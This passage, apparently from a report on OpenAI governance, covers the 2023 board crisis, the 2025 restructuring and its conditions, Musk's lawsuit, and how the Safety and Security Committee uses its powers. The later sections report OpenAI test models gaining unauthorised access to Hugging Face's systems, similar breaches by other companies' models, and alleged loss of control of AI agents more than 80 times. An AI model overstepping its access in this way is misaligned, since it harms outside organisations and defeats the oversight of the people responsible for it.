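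Microsoft's offer also weakened the board's last resort, which was to let OpenAI collapse. When executives warned that OpenAI would collapse without Altman and that this would betray the mission, Toner replied that letting the company be destroyed could be consistent with the mission. The remark outraged employees, who quoted it in their letter. It was a defensible reading of OpenAI's purpose, since a charity that exists to make AI benefit humanity does not have to keep a particular company alive. Sutskever said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which he would agree. But in November 2023 collapse would not have stopped the work, because the same people would have built the same systems at Microsoft, where no nonprofit had control.

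The board never found out whether the employees would really leave. A mass departure would have cost the employees money too, because their OpenAI shares would have lost much of their value, unless Microsoft had compensated them. A board with more time and support might have waited to find out.

### What the board failed to explain

The directors could have tried to win some of these people over, but they gave them almost no evidence. Staff wrote in their letter that OpenAI's leadership had repeatedly asked for specific facts and that the board had "never provided any written evidence", according to InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter*. Nadella testified more than two years later that he "never got clarity" about the lack of candour. Employees had to judge a chief executive they knew on a one-sentence accusation from people most of them had probably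 never met.

The board had 52 pages of accusations, but much of the material was second-hand. Most or all of the screenshots in Sutskever's memo came from Murati. One passage concerned whether Altman had misled colleagues about a safety review of the GPT-4 Turbo model, but Sutskever admitted under questioning that he did not know whether the model had gone through the review. He had not spoken to several people named in the memo, and when asked why, he said it "didn't occur" to him. If the board had published the memo that weekend, Altman's supporters could have attacked it on these points.

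Murati could have helped the board most. She had supplied much of the evidence, the staff respected her, and she ran the company for two days. But she did not tell employees about her part in the decision. Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week* reports that Toner said in her deposition that Murati was "waiting to see which way the wind would blow" and did not realise "that she was the wind". Toner has an interest in sharing the blame, but her remark shows how much the board's plan relied on a manager who had not agreed to defend it in public.

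### Amoral drift

Some legal scholars think the board's defeat was an example of "amoral drift", a term the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales coined in 2017 for the tendency of companies to shed their social commitments under market pressure. They imagined a bidder who offers to buy a "clean" company and raise its profits by making it "dirty", for example by polluting more. A small shareholder may dislike the plan but accept the offer, because one person's shares will not decide the outcome. If enough shareholders reason this way, the bid succeeds. Directors who want to keep their jobs expect such a bid and make the company dirty themselves. Hart and Zingales proposed shifting power away from shareholders, for instance with unequal voting rights or a board like that of a charitable foundation.

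OpenAI had already done that, which is why its case interested scholars. *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance* (Tallarita, 2023), which appeared two weeks after Altman's return, was the first to apply the idea to AI companies. Tallarita, who teaches at Harvard Law School, accepted that good governance could help for a while, but concluded that even the most creative company structure could not replace public regulation of catastrophic risks (Board Agenda, 2023). If an AI system became uncontrollable, it would be too late for a board to "pull the plug".

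*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* builds on his article and argues that when shareholders have no power, "superstakeholders" push a company towards profit. These are employees and suppliers who own large stakes in the company's future profits. An employee on a fixed salary usually prefers a stable company, since they may lose their job if a risky strategy fails and gain little if it succeeds. Owning shares reverses that preference. Unlike ordinary shareholders, employees and suppliers can also cripple the company by leaving. On this view, OpenAI and Anthropic protected themselves against shareholders but then gave the same profit motive to employees and suppliers, who have more leverage.

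By this argument, the 2019 restructuring mattered so much in 2023 because it gave employees a financial interest in how the board used its powers, even though it left those powers formally unchanged. Under the 2015 structure, employees had no shares that could lose value when a chief executive left.

This explanation is less certain as an account of November 2023, and the chapter presents it as speculation. Hart and Zingales described a slow process in which a company chooses profit in one decision after another. The OpenAI board was not trying to give up profit, so the episode did not directly test whether a mission can prevail over money. A board that cannot replace a chief executive it distrusts would arguably do even worse if it tried to cancel a product worth billions, although a specific danger backed by test results might have divided the staff, which the vague complaint about candour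 did not.

Later events give the idea of drift some support. The new directors came mostly from government and the technology industry. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified for Musk that they lacked their predecessors' safety experience. In 2024 OpenAI disbanded her team and another working on keeping advanced AI under human control. Her testimony shows a change of direction after the old board left, but not that the old board would have prevented it.

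The chapter suggests paying employees partly in shares whose number depends on safety results. It acknowledges that safety is hard to measure and that such awards usually run for about three years, while the worst risks may take longer to appear. Another proposal is for companies to borrow at low interest, on terms that turn the debt into shares if the founders abandon the mission. This would reduce existing owners' share of the company, but few investors want to lend on such terms.

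### Could a better-prepared board have won?

Many people involved blamed the execution. Shear said the board had handled the process "very badly", and Nadella called it "amateur city". Sutskever testified that the process was rushed because the directors were inexperienced, and that he had not expected employees to "feel strongly either way". Commentators at the business school IMD called the result an "own goal" for AI safety because it strengthened the people who wanted to move fastest. If poor execution was the cause, the structure was sound and more capable directors could have made it work.

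WilmerHale fairly faulted the directors for not warning key stakeholders or hearing Altman out before dismissing him, but this criticism understates their dilemma. Either step would have alerted Altman, and they believed he would then have stopped them. Secrecy was therefore reasonable until the dismissal on Friday afternoon. After that it had no purpose, and their silence over the weekend is much harder to defend.

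A different reply is that mission boards need independent sources of information as well as legal powers. McCauley testified that OpenAI's structure depended on its managers to keep the board informed, which left the directors relying on the people they were supposed to supervise. Investigators reporting to the board rather than to Altman could have checked Murati's account with the other people involved. The new board took a small step in this direction in March 2024 by setting up an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors.

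The board would also have needed allies and a public case for its decision. It could have secured a successor willing to defend the removal and prepared a statement with at least a few verified examples. Before any crisis, it might have negotiated a contract that guaranteed computing power through a change of leadership. These steps would not have stopped employees from leaving, but if even a third had stayed, the board could have kept the company running under a new chief executive, and Microsoft's offer would have been much less of a threat.

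## What did OpenAI's 2025 restructuring change?

OpenAI's nonprofit kept its legal powers after the crisis of November 2023, but in December 2024 OpenAI's leaders proposed to end most of them. Under their plan, a public benefit corporation (PBC) would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business", while the nonprofit would run charitable projects in health care, education and science. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) concludes that the nonprofit would have had no more say over the company than any other minority stockholder.

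OpenAI completed a different restructuring on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still appoints the company's directors and can stop the release of a model. But it no longer manages the business, and it gave up its claim to all profits above the investors' caps in return for about a quarter of the company's stock.

### How the plan changed

OpenAI's board had to put a price on what the nonprofit was giving up, which became much harder in February 2025, when a group of investors led by Elon Musk offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets. The board refused, but the offer suggested that they were worth far more than the roughly $30 billion stake that press reports had mentioned in January. Fortune (2025) reported that Altman had suggested paying about half of what Musk offered.

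The bid also gave OpenAI's managers a reason of their own to keep the nonprofit in charge. According to Fortune, they were considering special powers that could help the nonprofit's board fend off hostile takeovers and overrule other investors.

In April 2025, the Not For Private Gain coalition, which opposed the plan, addressed *An Open Letter* to the attorneys general. The letter said that OpenAI's charitable purpose is to make AGI benefit humanity, not to build it. It argued that control over how AGI is developed was so important to this purpose that giving it up would breach the directors' duty to the public. On that reasoning, even a generous payment would not have made the plan lawful.

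On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control of the new PBC and that the profit caps would be removed. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) attributes the reversal on control to "engagement and prompting" by the attorneys general of Delaware and California. Musk's lawsuit and the public campaign were also under way by then, so outsiders cannot tell how much each contributed. OpenAI later said that the nonprofit's stake would exceed $100 billion.

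### Why two attorneys general had a say

An ordinary company can reorganise if enough of its owners agree, but a charity has no owners, so the state attorney general protects the interests of the people the charity is meant to help.

OpenAI is a Delaware nonprofit, so Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, represents its beneficiaries, whom her office describes as "all of humanity". California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also had authority because state law makes him responsible for out-of-state charities that do business or hold assets in California, where OpenAI has its headquarters.

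The nonprofit's control over OpenAI was a charitable asset. If the directors had given it up for too little, they would have moved wealth from the public to private investors. Jennings began her review in October 2024 and hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser, Moelis & Company, to examine the terms. She wanted the safety mission to come first, the nonprofit to stay in control, and the price to be fair.

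The California and Delaware attorneys general each agreed not to object to the deal if OpenAI accepted a list of conditions, but neither formally approved it. The conditions are known together as the restructuring agreements. California's conditions are in a memorandum that Bonta's office and OpenAI signed, and Delaware's are in a "statement of no objection". The California Attorney General (2025) relied on information from OpenAI and reserved all rights, so his promise not to object would lapse if OpenAI had left out material facts.

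### Who owns the company

When the deal closed, the Foundation held 26% of OpenAI Group PBC, a stake worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees, former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. All now own ordinary stock with no cap on returns.

Under the old structure, the nonprofit reportedly held about 2% of the equity, but it was also entitled to everything left after investors had reached their caps. The new terms therefore give it more if OpenAI does fairly well and less if OpenAI does extremely well. Suppose the caps had limited everyone else to a total of $1 trillion. If OpenAI paid out $500 billion, the nonprofit would have received $10 billion under the old terms and would receive $130 billion under the new ones. If OpenAI paid out $10 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $9 trillion under the old terms and would receive $2.6 trillion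 under the new ones. In this example, the nonprofit would receive the same amount under either set of terms if the total payout were about $1.35 trillion. Outsiders cannot calculate the actual break-even point because OpenAI has not published the details of its caps.

A warrant, which is a right to receive more shares later, partly makes up for the loss. OpenAI says the Foundation will receive "significant additional equity" if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, and that the number of shares grows with the price. OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares the Foundation could receive.

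Some critics thought the nonprofit had sold too cheaply. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* cites the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who argued that a fair deal would have left the nonprofit with more than half of the company, because it was giving up most of the gains from a successful AGI. OpenAI replies that its financial advisers were independent and its board was unanimous. Neither valuation can be checked without the terms of the caps and the warrant.

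### Who appoints the directors

The Foundation's power comes from a special class of shares, Class N common stock, and not from its 26% stake. Class N gives the Foundation's board the sole right to appoint the PBC's directors, and the right to remove them. The Foundation keeps these rights even if new share sales shrink its stake. The stake appears to have shrunk already. Not For Private Gain (2026) put it at close to $200 billion in September, which is about 23% of the $852 billion valuation that Fortune (2026) reported in June.

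While the Foundation holds Class N stock, the PBC needs its written approval to change the stated mission, sell the company or most of its assets, issue more Class N stock, or weaken the Class N rights. The PBC also needs this approval to create new shares that can vote in director elections, except for one existing class. A stock market listing would not by itself let public investors choose the board.

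According to Not For Private Gain, the PBC's certificate of incorporation lets stockholders, as well as the Foundation, remove directors. Stockholders need a two-thirds vote and cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If the Foundation voted its original 26% against a removal, about nine in ten of the other shares would have to support it. The Foundation would then choose the replacement. Investors could use this power to punish a director who cost them money, but would struggle to take over the board with it.

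The restructuring also changed who can dismiss the chief executive. In 2023 a simple majority of the nonprofit's board could do so. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026), an e-commerce newsletter's account of documents from the Musk trial, reports that dismissal now requires a two-thirds vote of the PBC's non-employee directors. This rule would not have prevented Altman's removal in 2023, because all three non-employee directors voted against him, though it looks like a response to that event. If the PBC's directors refused to dismiss a chief executive, the Foundation could still replace them with directors who would.

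Under the memorandum, the Foundation's board can also decide to give up its Class N stock, so the arrangement lasts only as long as the directors want to keep it.

### What OpenAI agreed to

The attorneys general can enforce all of the conditions. Bonta's office can take disputes over the memorandum to the San Francisco Superior Court, and Jennings can sue on behalf of the Foundation's beneficiaries. The Foundation or the PBC's stockholders could also go to court over some conditions. The memorandum ends only if both sides agree in writing. It sets no fines and gives users, employees and donors no right to enforce it.

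#### The duty to consider only the mission

On safety and security issues, the PBC's directors must consider only the mission and "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders or ...". This is much stricter than the ordinary PBC duty to balance interests. It also seems to rule out the argument that a profitable release would serve the mission by making the Foundation richer, since the Foundation is a stockholder.

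It is not always clear which issues the rule covers, because the memorandum does not define "safety and security issues" beyond including everything the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) decides. Not For Private Gain criticized the rule for not expressly covering other decisions where profit and mission can conflict, such as lobbying. If OpenAI lobbied against a law requiring safety tests, its directors might call this a public policy matter and weigh the cost to stockholders.

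The Foundation can enforce this duty by removing directors who ignore it. Stockholders might also be able to sue, because the duty is in the PBC's certificate of incorporation, but few would pay for a lawsuit to make directors disregard stockholders' profits.

#### The power to halt a release

The SSC is a committee of the Foundation's board, so its members owe their duty to the charity. It oversees how the whole group develops and releases models, and it can require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even when a model passes the company's own risk thresholds. This power matters because managers help to write those thresholds, which may not cover a new danger.

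Since the committee belongs to the Foundation and the models belong to the PBC, the two had to sign a contract giving the SSC an "effective approval right" over the PBC's safety and security actions. The Foundation can enforce that contract. Bonta must receive a copy, any important amendments, and advance notice of material changes to the committee's authority. Not For Private Gain argues that the attorneys general could also step in if the committee let a dangerous model through for commercial reasons.

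The full extent of the power is not public. The memorandum defines it partly by a September 2024 board resolution and by OpenAI's "current practice" before the restructuring, and OpenAI has published neither the resolution nor the contract. The committee's chair has testified, however, that it twice formally asked for a model to be delayed.

#### Directors who sit on both boards

The Foundation's board is a weak check on the PBC's board when the same people sit on both. OpenAI listed eight members of the Foundation's first board after the restructuring, and seven of them also sat on the PBC's board. The exception was Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the SSC. The agreements bar the SSC's chair from the PBC's board but allow the chair to attend its meetings and see everything its directors receive. The committee's other members may serve on both boards.

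OpenAI had a year from the restructuring to ensure that at least one more Foundation director did not sit on the PBC's board. By September 2026, a month before the deadline, it had not named anyone. Even if it complied, almost all of the Foundation's directors could still sit on both boards.

Directors who sit on both the Foundation's and the PBC's boards must take annual training on their separate duties from the PBC's own compliance officer and outside lawyers. A majority of the PBC's directors must also be independent, meaning they are not managers and have no relationship that could compromise their judgment. The PBC's board decides who meets that test. Only the attorneys general are likely to enforce these rules, because the Foundation's directors would have to enforce them against themselves.

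#### Staff, research and models for the nonprofit

The PBC must give the Foundation the staff, research, intellectual property and AI models that it reasonably needs for its mission, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. The PBC cannot end the agreement without the Foundation's consent.

This condition is one of the strongest on paper. The old board depended on managers for information, whereas the SSC could now ask for engineers to run its own tests on an unreleased model. The Foundation can enforce the agreement as a contract, and the attorneys general can enforce the promise behind it. But the Foundation has to ask for this help first, and its board, made up mostly of PBC directors, may not want to.

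#### Reports and notice

The PBC must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year, whereas Delaware law requires only a statement to stockholders every two years. The memorandum does not list what the report must contain, so OpenAI could comply without mentioning a delayed model or a safety failure. Only the attorneys general can enforce this requirement.

The office of California Attorney General Rob Bonta can learn more in private meetings. Members of a Foundation committee must be available to meet with it twice a year, and senior PBC staff every quarter.

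The Foundation must also give Bonta at least 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control of the PBC, a change to the mission, a reduction of the Class N rights, or a move of either headquarters out of California. The notice period begins only when OpenAI has supplied all the important facts, and the Foundation must pay for experts to help Bonta's office review the proposal. Delaware also receives advance notice of significant governance changes. Notice gives an attorney general time to go to court but not the power to veto a change.

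#### The OpenAI Charter

OpenAI also had to keep its Charter as the statement of principles that guides how the PBC pursues the mission. In the Charter, which predates the for-profit company, OpenAI promises to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project that is close to building AGI first. An attorney in Jennings's office called the Charter "one of the key concessions". Not For Private Gain welcomed the concession but noted that the promise does not legally bind the PBC, because it is not in the certificate of incorporation. The attorneys general can insist that OpenAI keep the Charter, but they probably could not force it to fulfill the promise to stop competing.

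### The old and new structures compared

| | Before the restructuring (2019–2025) | First plan (December 2024) | Outcome (October 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the business | The nonprofit's board | The PBC's board | The PBC's board, appointed by the Foundation |
| Does the mission outrank profit? | Yes | No | Only on safety and security |
| Power to halt a release | The nonprofit | The PBC | The Foundation's SSC and the PBC |
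| Investors' returns | Capped | Caps not mentioned | No cap |
| Nonprofit's financial claim | About 2%, plus all profit above the caps | A stake reportedly worth $30 billion | 26%, worth $130 billion, plus a warrant |
| Who governs AGI | The nonprofit | Not mentioned | The PBC, subject to the SSC |
| What attorneys general oversee | The nonprofit's management of the business | Almost nothing at the PBC | The Foundation's powers and the agreed conditions |

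The change concerning AGI was larger than the table shows. OpenAI had promised that the nonprofit alone would govern AGI, and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology excluded AGI. The nonprofit was therefore free to decide that AGI should not be sold at all. Microsoft's rights no longer exclude AGI, so that decision would now be much harder.

### Was it a good exchange for the public?

Taylor (2025), who chairs both boards, made OpenAI's case in *Built to benefit everyone* on the day the deal closed. He argued that the nonprofit now has "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives", and that its stake will grow with the business and pay for its philanthropy, beginning with a $25 billion commitment. OpenAI also says that conventional stock makes it easier to raise capital and keep talented staff, and that having nearly the same people on both boards avoids "fragmented governance".

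The argument about capital is convincing. OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing in 2026, and an analyst told Fortune that the company has few other places to raise the enormous sums it needs. The argument about philanthropy is a weaker defence of the change in control. The nonprofit's original task was to make sure AGI went well for everyone, and grants cannot replace that, because a foundation can spend $130 billion well and still fail to stop the company it controls from doing harm.

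The coalition Not For Private Gain said the restructuring "plainly does not advance" OpenAI's charitable mission, but called it a substantial improvement on the first plan. Its members, who include a former OpenAI employee, most welcomed the duty to consider only the mission and the Safety and Security Committee's approval right. The loss of control over AGI saddened them most, because OpenAI had created its commercial arm only to fund that goal. By September 2026, the coalition was calling the restructuring "a major loss for the public".

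The consumer group Public Citizen was more critical and had asked both attorneys general to reject the plan. Its co-president, Robert Weissman, called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no sign that it had ever made the company follow its values (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). The nonprofit did at least try in 2023, when it dismissed Altman, but the attempt failed. Weissman's complaint is about the people who hold the powers, and the agreements cannot resolve it.

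OpenAI may also have had a self-interested reason to accept nonprofit control. If the Foundation's directors are loyal mainly to the company, Class N stock protects them and the managers they support from Microsoft and other large investors. Not For Private Gain makes this point and notes that companies often use such powers to entrench their founders. The shares could protect a cautious board from investors, but they could also leave the attorneys general as the only outside check on a reckless board.

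### Musk's lawsuit

While the attorneys general negotiated, Musk was trying to undo OpenAI's commercial structure in court. He had helped found OpenAI and given it about $38 million in its early years. He first sued in a California state court in February 2024, then filed a new case, *Musk v. Altman*, in federal court that August. He claimed that Altman and Greg Brockman had betrayed the charitable purpose of his gifts and enriched themselves, and that Microsoft had helped them.

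Musk asked the court to award about $150 billion to a charitable trust and to unwind OpenAI's for-profit structure, according to Fortune (2026). He also wanted Altman removed from OpenAI's board. OpenAI's lawyers replied that Musk had donated without conditions and that the company had to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind.

The trial in Oakland lasted three weeks. On 18 May 2026, a nine-member jury took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had missed the legal deadline for suing, as WNYC's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* reports. The jury's role was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding and dismissed the case, including the claim against Microsoft.

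The verdict removed an obstacle to OpenAI's listing but did not clear OpenAI of the accusation. The Decoder (2026) reports that the jurors answered only questions about the deadline on the verdict form and never reached Musk's allegations. No court has therefore decided whether OpenAI's leaders betrayed its early donors. The case also did not test the restructuring agreements, which Musk had no power to enforce.

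The result also shows a problem for donors who want to hold a charity to its mission. When a charity changes in stages over several years, as OpenAI did, a donor who sues at the first stage may have little harm to point to, but waiting until the last may be too late. An attorney general who receives regular information and advance notice is better placed to act in time.

Musk called the ruling a technicality and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. That court had issued no reported decision by early December 2026. Musk would have to overturn the finding that he sued too late before a court could consider whether OpenAI had broken its promises.

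## Has the OpenAI Foundation used its powers?

The best evidence that the OpenAI Foundation has used its powers comes from the trial of Musk's lawsuit. On 12 May 2026 Zico Kolter, who chairs the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), testified that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said it had also asked for more information before its final review on many other occasions, and that this too had delayed a model. According to Not For Private Gain, Kolter also said that nobody at the company had pushed back.

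Outsiders don't know which models Kolter meant, what worried the committee, when it requested the delays or how long they lasted. The committee existed before the October 2025 restructuring, so it may have made one or both requests before then. The lack of pushback could mean that managers respect the committee, or that it has asked only for delays that cost the company little money. Kolter's testimony would fit a two-day wait for missing test results as well as a two-month wait that let a rival launch first, but only the longer delay would show that OpenAI put its mission ahead of money.

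The SSC also acts late in the process. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) explains that under OpenAI's safety rules, an internal advisory group assesses each model, and the chief executive or a delegate then decides whether it is safe to release. The SSC can overrule that decision, but it has to know enough about the model to see a reason to.

### The incident of July 2026

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had gained unauthorised access to the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models. The incident was the first serious public test of the new structure, because OpenAI's staff had made several safety decisions in the weeks before it.

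Not For Private Gain reconstructed those decisions, largely from OpenAI's publications. On 27 June staff traced suspicious activity to the tests but advised that stopping them "was not required". After another problem on 4 July they made a repair, and they resumed testing three days later. OpenAI took about a week to realise that its models were responsible for the break-in, and it realised this only after Hugging Face had reported the break-in publicly.

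Nothing public shows whether anyone told the SSC about the early warnings. The committee's best-known power is to halt a release, which could not help here because OpenAI had not released the models. Its wider mandate also covers model development, and if running a risky test counts as a safety and security action, the committee could have used its approval right to set conditions in advance. The contract that defines this right is not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether the SSC failed to use a power or never had it.

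Not For Private Gain rates OpenAI as "potentially noncompliant" with the duty to consider only the mission on safety questions. The incident is weak evidence of noncompliance. The duty binds the PBC's directors, but employees made the known decisions, and their reasons may have been unrelated to profit. Models from Anthropic and Meta have also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, so a different board might not have prevented the incident. The incident does show that a serious risk could build up for weeks without visible involvement by the body responsible for overseeing it.

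OpenAI said afterwards that the SSC would oversee its investigation. In August OpenAI published a technical report, while two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their own. Kolter had still not commented publicly by 10 September, according to the Chinese technology outlet CNMO科技's *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026). By then OpenAI had released its next major model, Astra. The SSC has the final say on releases, so it evidently chose not to stop this one, but what it asked for first is not public.

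### What critics found in September

A September 2026 report by the coalition Not For Private Gain assessed OpenAI's compliance with 20 conditions in the restructuring agreements. It found OpenAI compliant with five and presumed compliance with eight more, mostly because nothing public suggested a breach. It rated three as potentially breached and one as partly met, and could not yet judge the other three. The coalition found no definite violations, but it could confirm compliance with only a quarter of the conditions, so this result reflects OpenAI's limited disclosure as much as its conduct.

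#### No visible oversight staff

The SSC consists of part-time directors. The PBC must lend the Foundation whatever staff it reasonably needs, but Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that anyone at the Foundation works on overseeing the company. The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, and the appointments it has announced are for grantmaking and general operations. It has ample resources, with about $167 billion in OpenAI equity and share rights at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes.

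The closest OpenAI has come to an answer is the testimony of Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, at the Musk trial. A lawyer asked him whether the nonprofit had staff dedicated to AI safety research. He replied that the PBC is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization". The question was about research, and a foundation does not need its own research laboratory to supervise other people's safety work. It does need experts who can read the test results and ask for better ones.

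On 16 November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) would evaluate its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. Their findings could help the SSC considerably, but they can't replace people who work for the committee and investigate what it asks them to.

#### No chief executive

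The Foundation had no chief executive of its own when Not For Private Gain reported, ten months after the restructuring. A chief executive could hire oversight staff and press the PBC for information between board meetings. Without one, much of that work presumably falls to Taylor, who also chairs the PBC's board.

#### Overlapping boards

In July 2026 two finance executives, David Vélez and Robin Vince, joined the boards of both the Foundation and the PBC. The Foundation therefore used its power to appoint the PBC's directors, but these appointments increased the overlap between the two boards. Vélez and Vince also run companies that OpenAI features on its website as customers.

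Several longer-serving directors also have business ties. *OpenAI Report Card*, a review by critics of the restructuring, lists a $20 billion contract that OpenAI signed with the chip company Cerebras about two months after the agreements. Foundation directors Altman and Adam D'Angelo own shares in Cerebras. Taylor runs Sierra, a software company that is an OpenAI business partner. These ties don't prove that a director put a private interest first, but the directors are supposed to be willing to cost OpenAI money for the sake of the mission.

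OpenAI defends the overlap between the two boards, and shared directors learn about problems at the company sooner than a separate board would. The tax law scholar Ellen Aprill told Stokel-Walker that the agreements protect the mission better than OpenAI's earlier proposals did. But she also said of directors who serve on both that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

#### An outdated safety framework

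OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out how the company decides whether a model is safe enough to develop and release. OpenAI promised to review it at least once a year, but the version in force in September 2026 dated from April 2025. That version did not mention that the nonprofit and the PBC were now separate bodies, or that the SSC could halt a release. It also left the safeguards for models with "critical" capabilities, the most dangerous level, to a future update, which OpenAI had not written when it judged that Astra had critical hacking capabilities.

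In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with Californian and European rules. Not For Private Gain considers it weaker than the first, partly because it mostly covers models released to customers, not those OpenAI uses internally. Breaking this second framework can bring penalties under California's AI safety law, so OpenAI has attached the legal risk to the less demanding promises.

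OpenAI accepted part of the criticism before the coalition published it. On 18 August it announced that it would slow its training while it updated the Preparedness Framework, and it paused some work on Astra. It restarted its largest training run ten days later. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes how the company contains models during research and monitors those it uses internally. The July incident had exposed the most serious gaps in these two areas.

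In a separate complaint about Astra's release, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

### A second director outside the company

OpenAI had until late October 2026 to name a Foundation director, besides Kolter, who did not sit on the PBC's board. On 9 September the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who had led research at OpenAI on keeping AI systems under human control and later advised the US government on testing AI models. He joined the SSC and became a non-voting observer of the PBC's board.

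The appointment meets the condition, because an observer attends board meetings but is not a director. *OpenAI Report Card* agrees but calls the appointment the bare minimum. Christiano's observer role also lets him hear the company's directors discuss a decision before it reaches the SSC.

His arrival changes what the committee knows more than how the Foundation's board votes. Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors still sit on the PBC's board too. If Kolter and Christiano wanted to replace the PBC's directors, they would need four more votes for a simple majority, all from people who are PBC directors themselves.

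Christiano may be willing to challenge management. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to reduce the risk of permanently losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at roughly 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, and stressed that these were subjective guesses. He also said that joining did not mean he endorsed OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge AI developers by behaviour and results they can verify. The SSC does poorly by that standard, because almost everything known about its interventions comes from a few answers Kolter gave under oath.

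### The dismissal of three safety researchers

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR during the investigation of the July incident, and Balesni had also worked on it. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) reports OpenAI's account that the three had committed a "breach of trust" and that an investigation had found they broke policies on handling sensitive information. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

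Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their side in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the SSC and two other OpenAI bodies. They denied leaking a story to the press about new models that would be harder to monitor. They said Korbak had followed the policies in force at the time, while OpenAI was still writing rules for an unprecedented investigation. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems monitorable, and said board members and senior executives knew about it. Wang had been given access to an executive's email for recruiting and had asked OpenAI to remove it when she no longer needed it. She said she opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes.

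Outsiders cannot settle the dispute, because OpenAI has not published its investigation and the researchers have an obvious interest in how others see their conduct. The researchers agree with OpenAI that they communicated extensively with outsiders and that Wang opened the message, but they disagree about whether the company's rules allowed this. OpenAI was writing its rules as it went along, so both sides could easily have believed they were right.

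The dismissals matter for the Foundation even if OpenAI was justified. In 2023 the nonprofit's board depended on managers for information. Safety researchers can be another source for the directors if they feel free to contact the SSC or an outside evaluator, but the three said their former colleagues were now afraid to speak. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI consulted the SSC before dismissing two people who had worked on an investigation the committee was overseeing, or how the committee responded to the letter.

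The researchers worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a reason to end its work with METR. That has not happened so far, and five weeks later OpenAI named METR as one of four organisations serving as embedded assessors.

### The missing mission report

The PBC had a year to publish its first report on its mission. If that year began when the restructuring closed, the report was due by 28 October 2026. No published report had been found by early December.

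The Not For Private Gain coalition had asked OpenAI to say in the report which decisions count as "safety and security", when the SSC had delayed a model and why, and what staff and money the committee had. It also wanted to know whether anyone had warned the committee before the July incident and whether the committee had reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon. The agreements do not require the report to answer any of these questions, so even a report published on time might not have answered them. But publishing a report is one of the few duties that anyone can check, and missing the date would be a breach that the attorneys general could easily prove.

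### California goes to court

The strongest known response to the July incident came from outside the Foundation. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation in September and sued on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names both the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC as defendants. He alleges that they misled the public about safety and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

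Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation. OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of AI agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Bonta says OpenAI refused to give details of the rest and answered his subpoenas largely with public information and redacted messages. The restructuring agreements entitle his office to regular meetings with the Foundation and senior PBC staff, but if his account is accurate, those meetings did not give him the information he needed.

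OpenAI rejects this account. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the lawsuit appears to single out OpenAI over a problem every major AI developer has identified (*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). He said the company had strengthened its safeguards, published detailed reports and engaged constructively with Bonta's office. The court has not yet ruled on the allegations.

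Bonta based the case on California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws rather than on a breach of the restructuring agreements. He has not publicly explained the choice, but under the agreements he would need evidence of what directors discussed to prove that they had considered stockholders' profits. The agreements also set no fines, whereas the unfair competition law lets him seek $2,500 from each defendant for every violation. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, those penalties would total only $200,000 per defendant, so his requests for binding safety orders and the surrender of profits matter far more.

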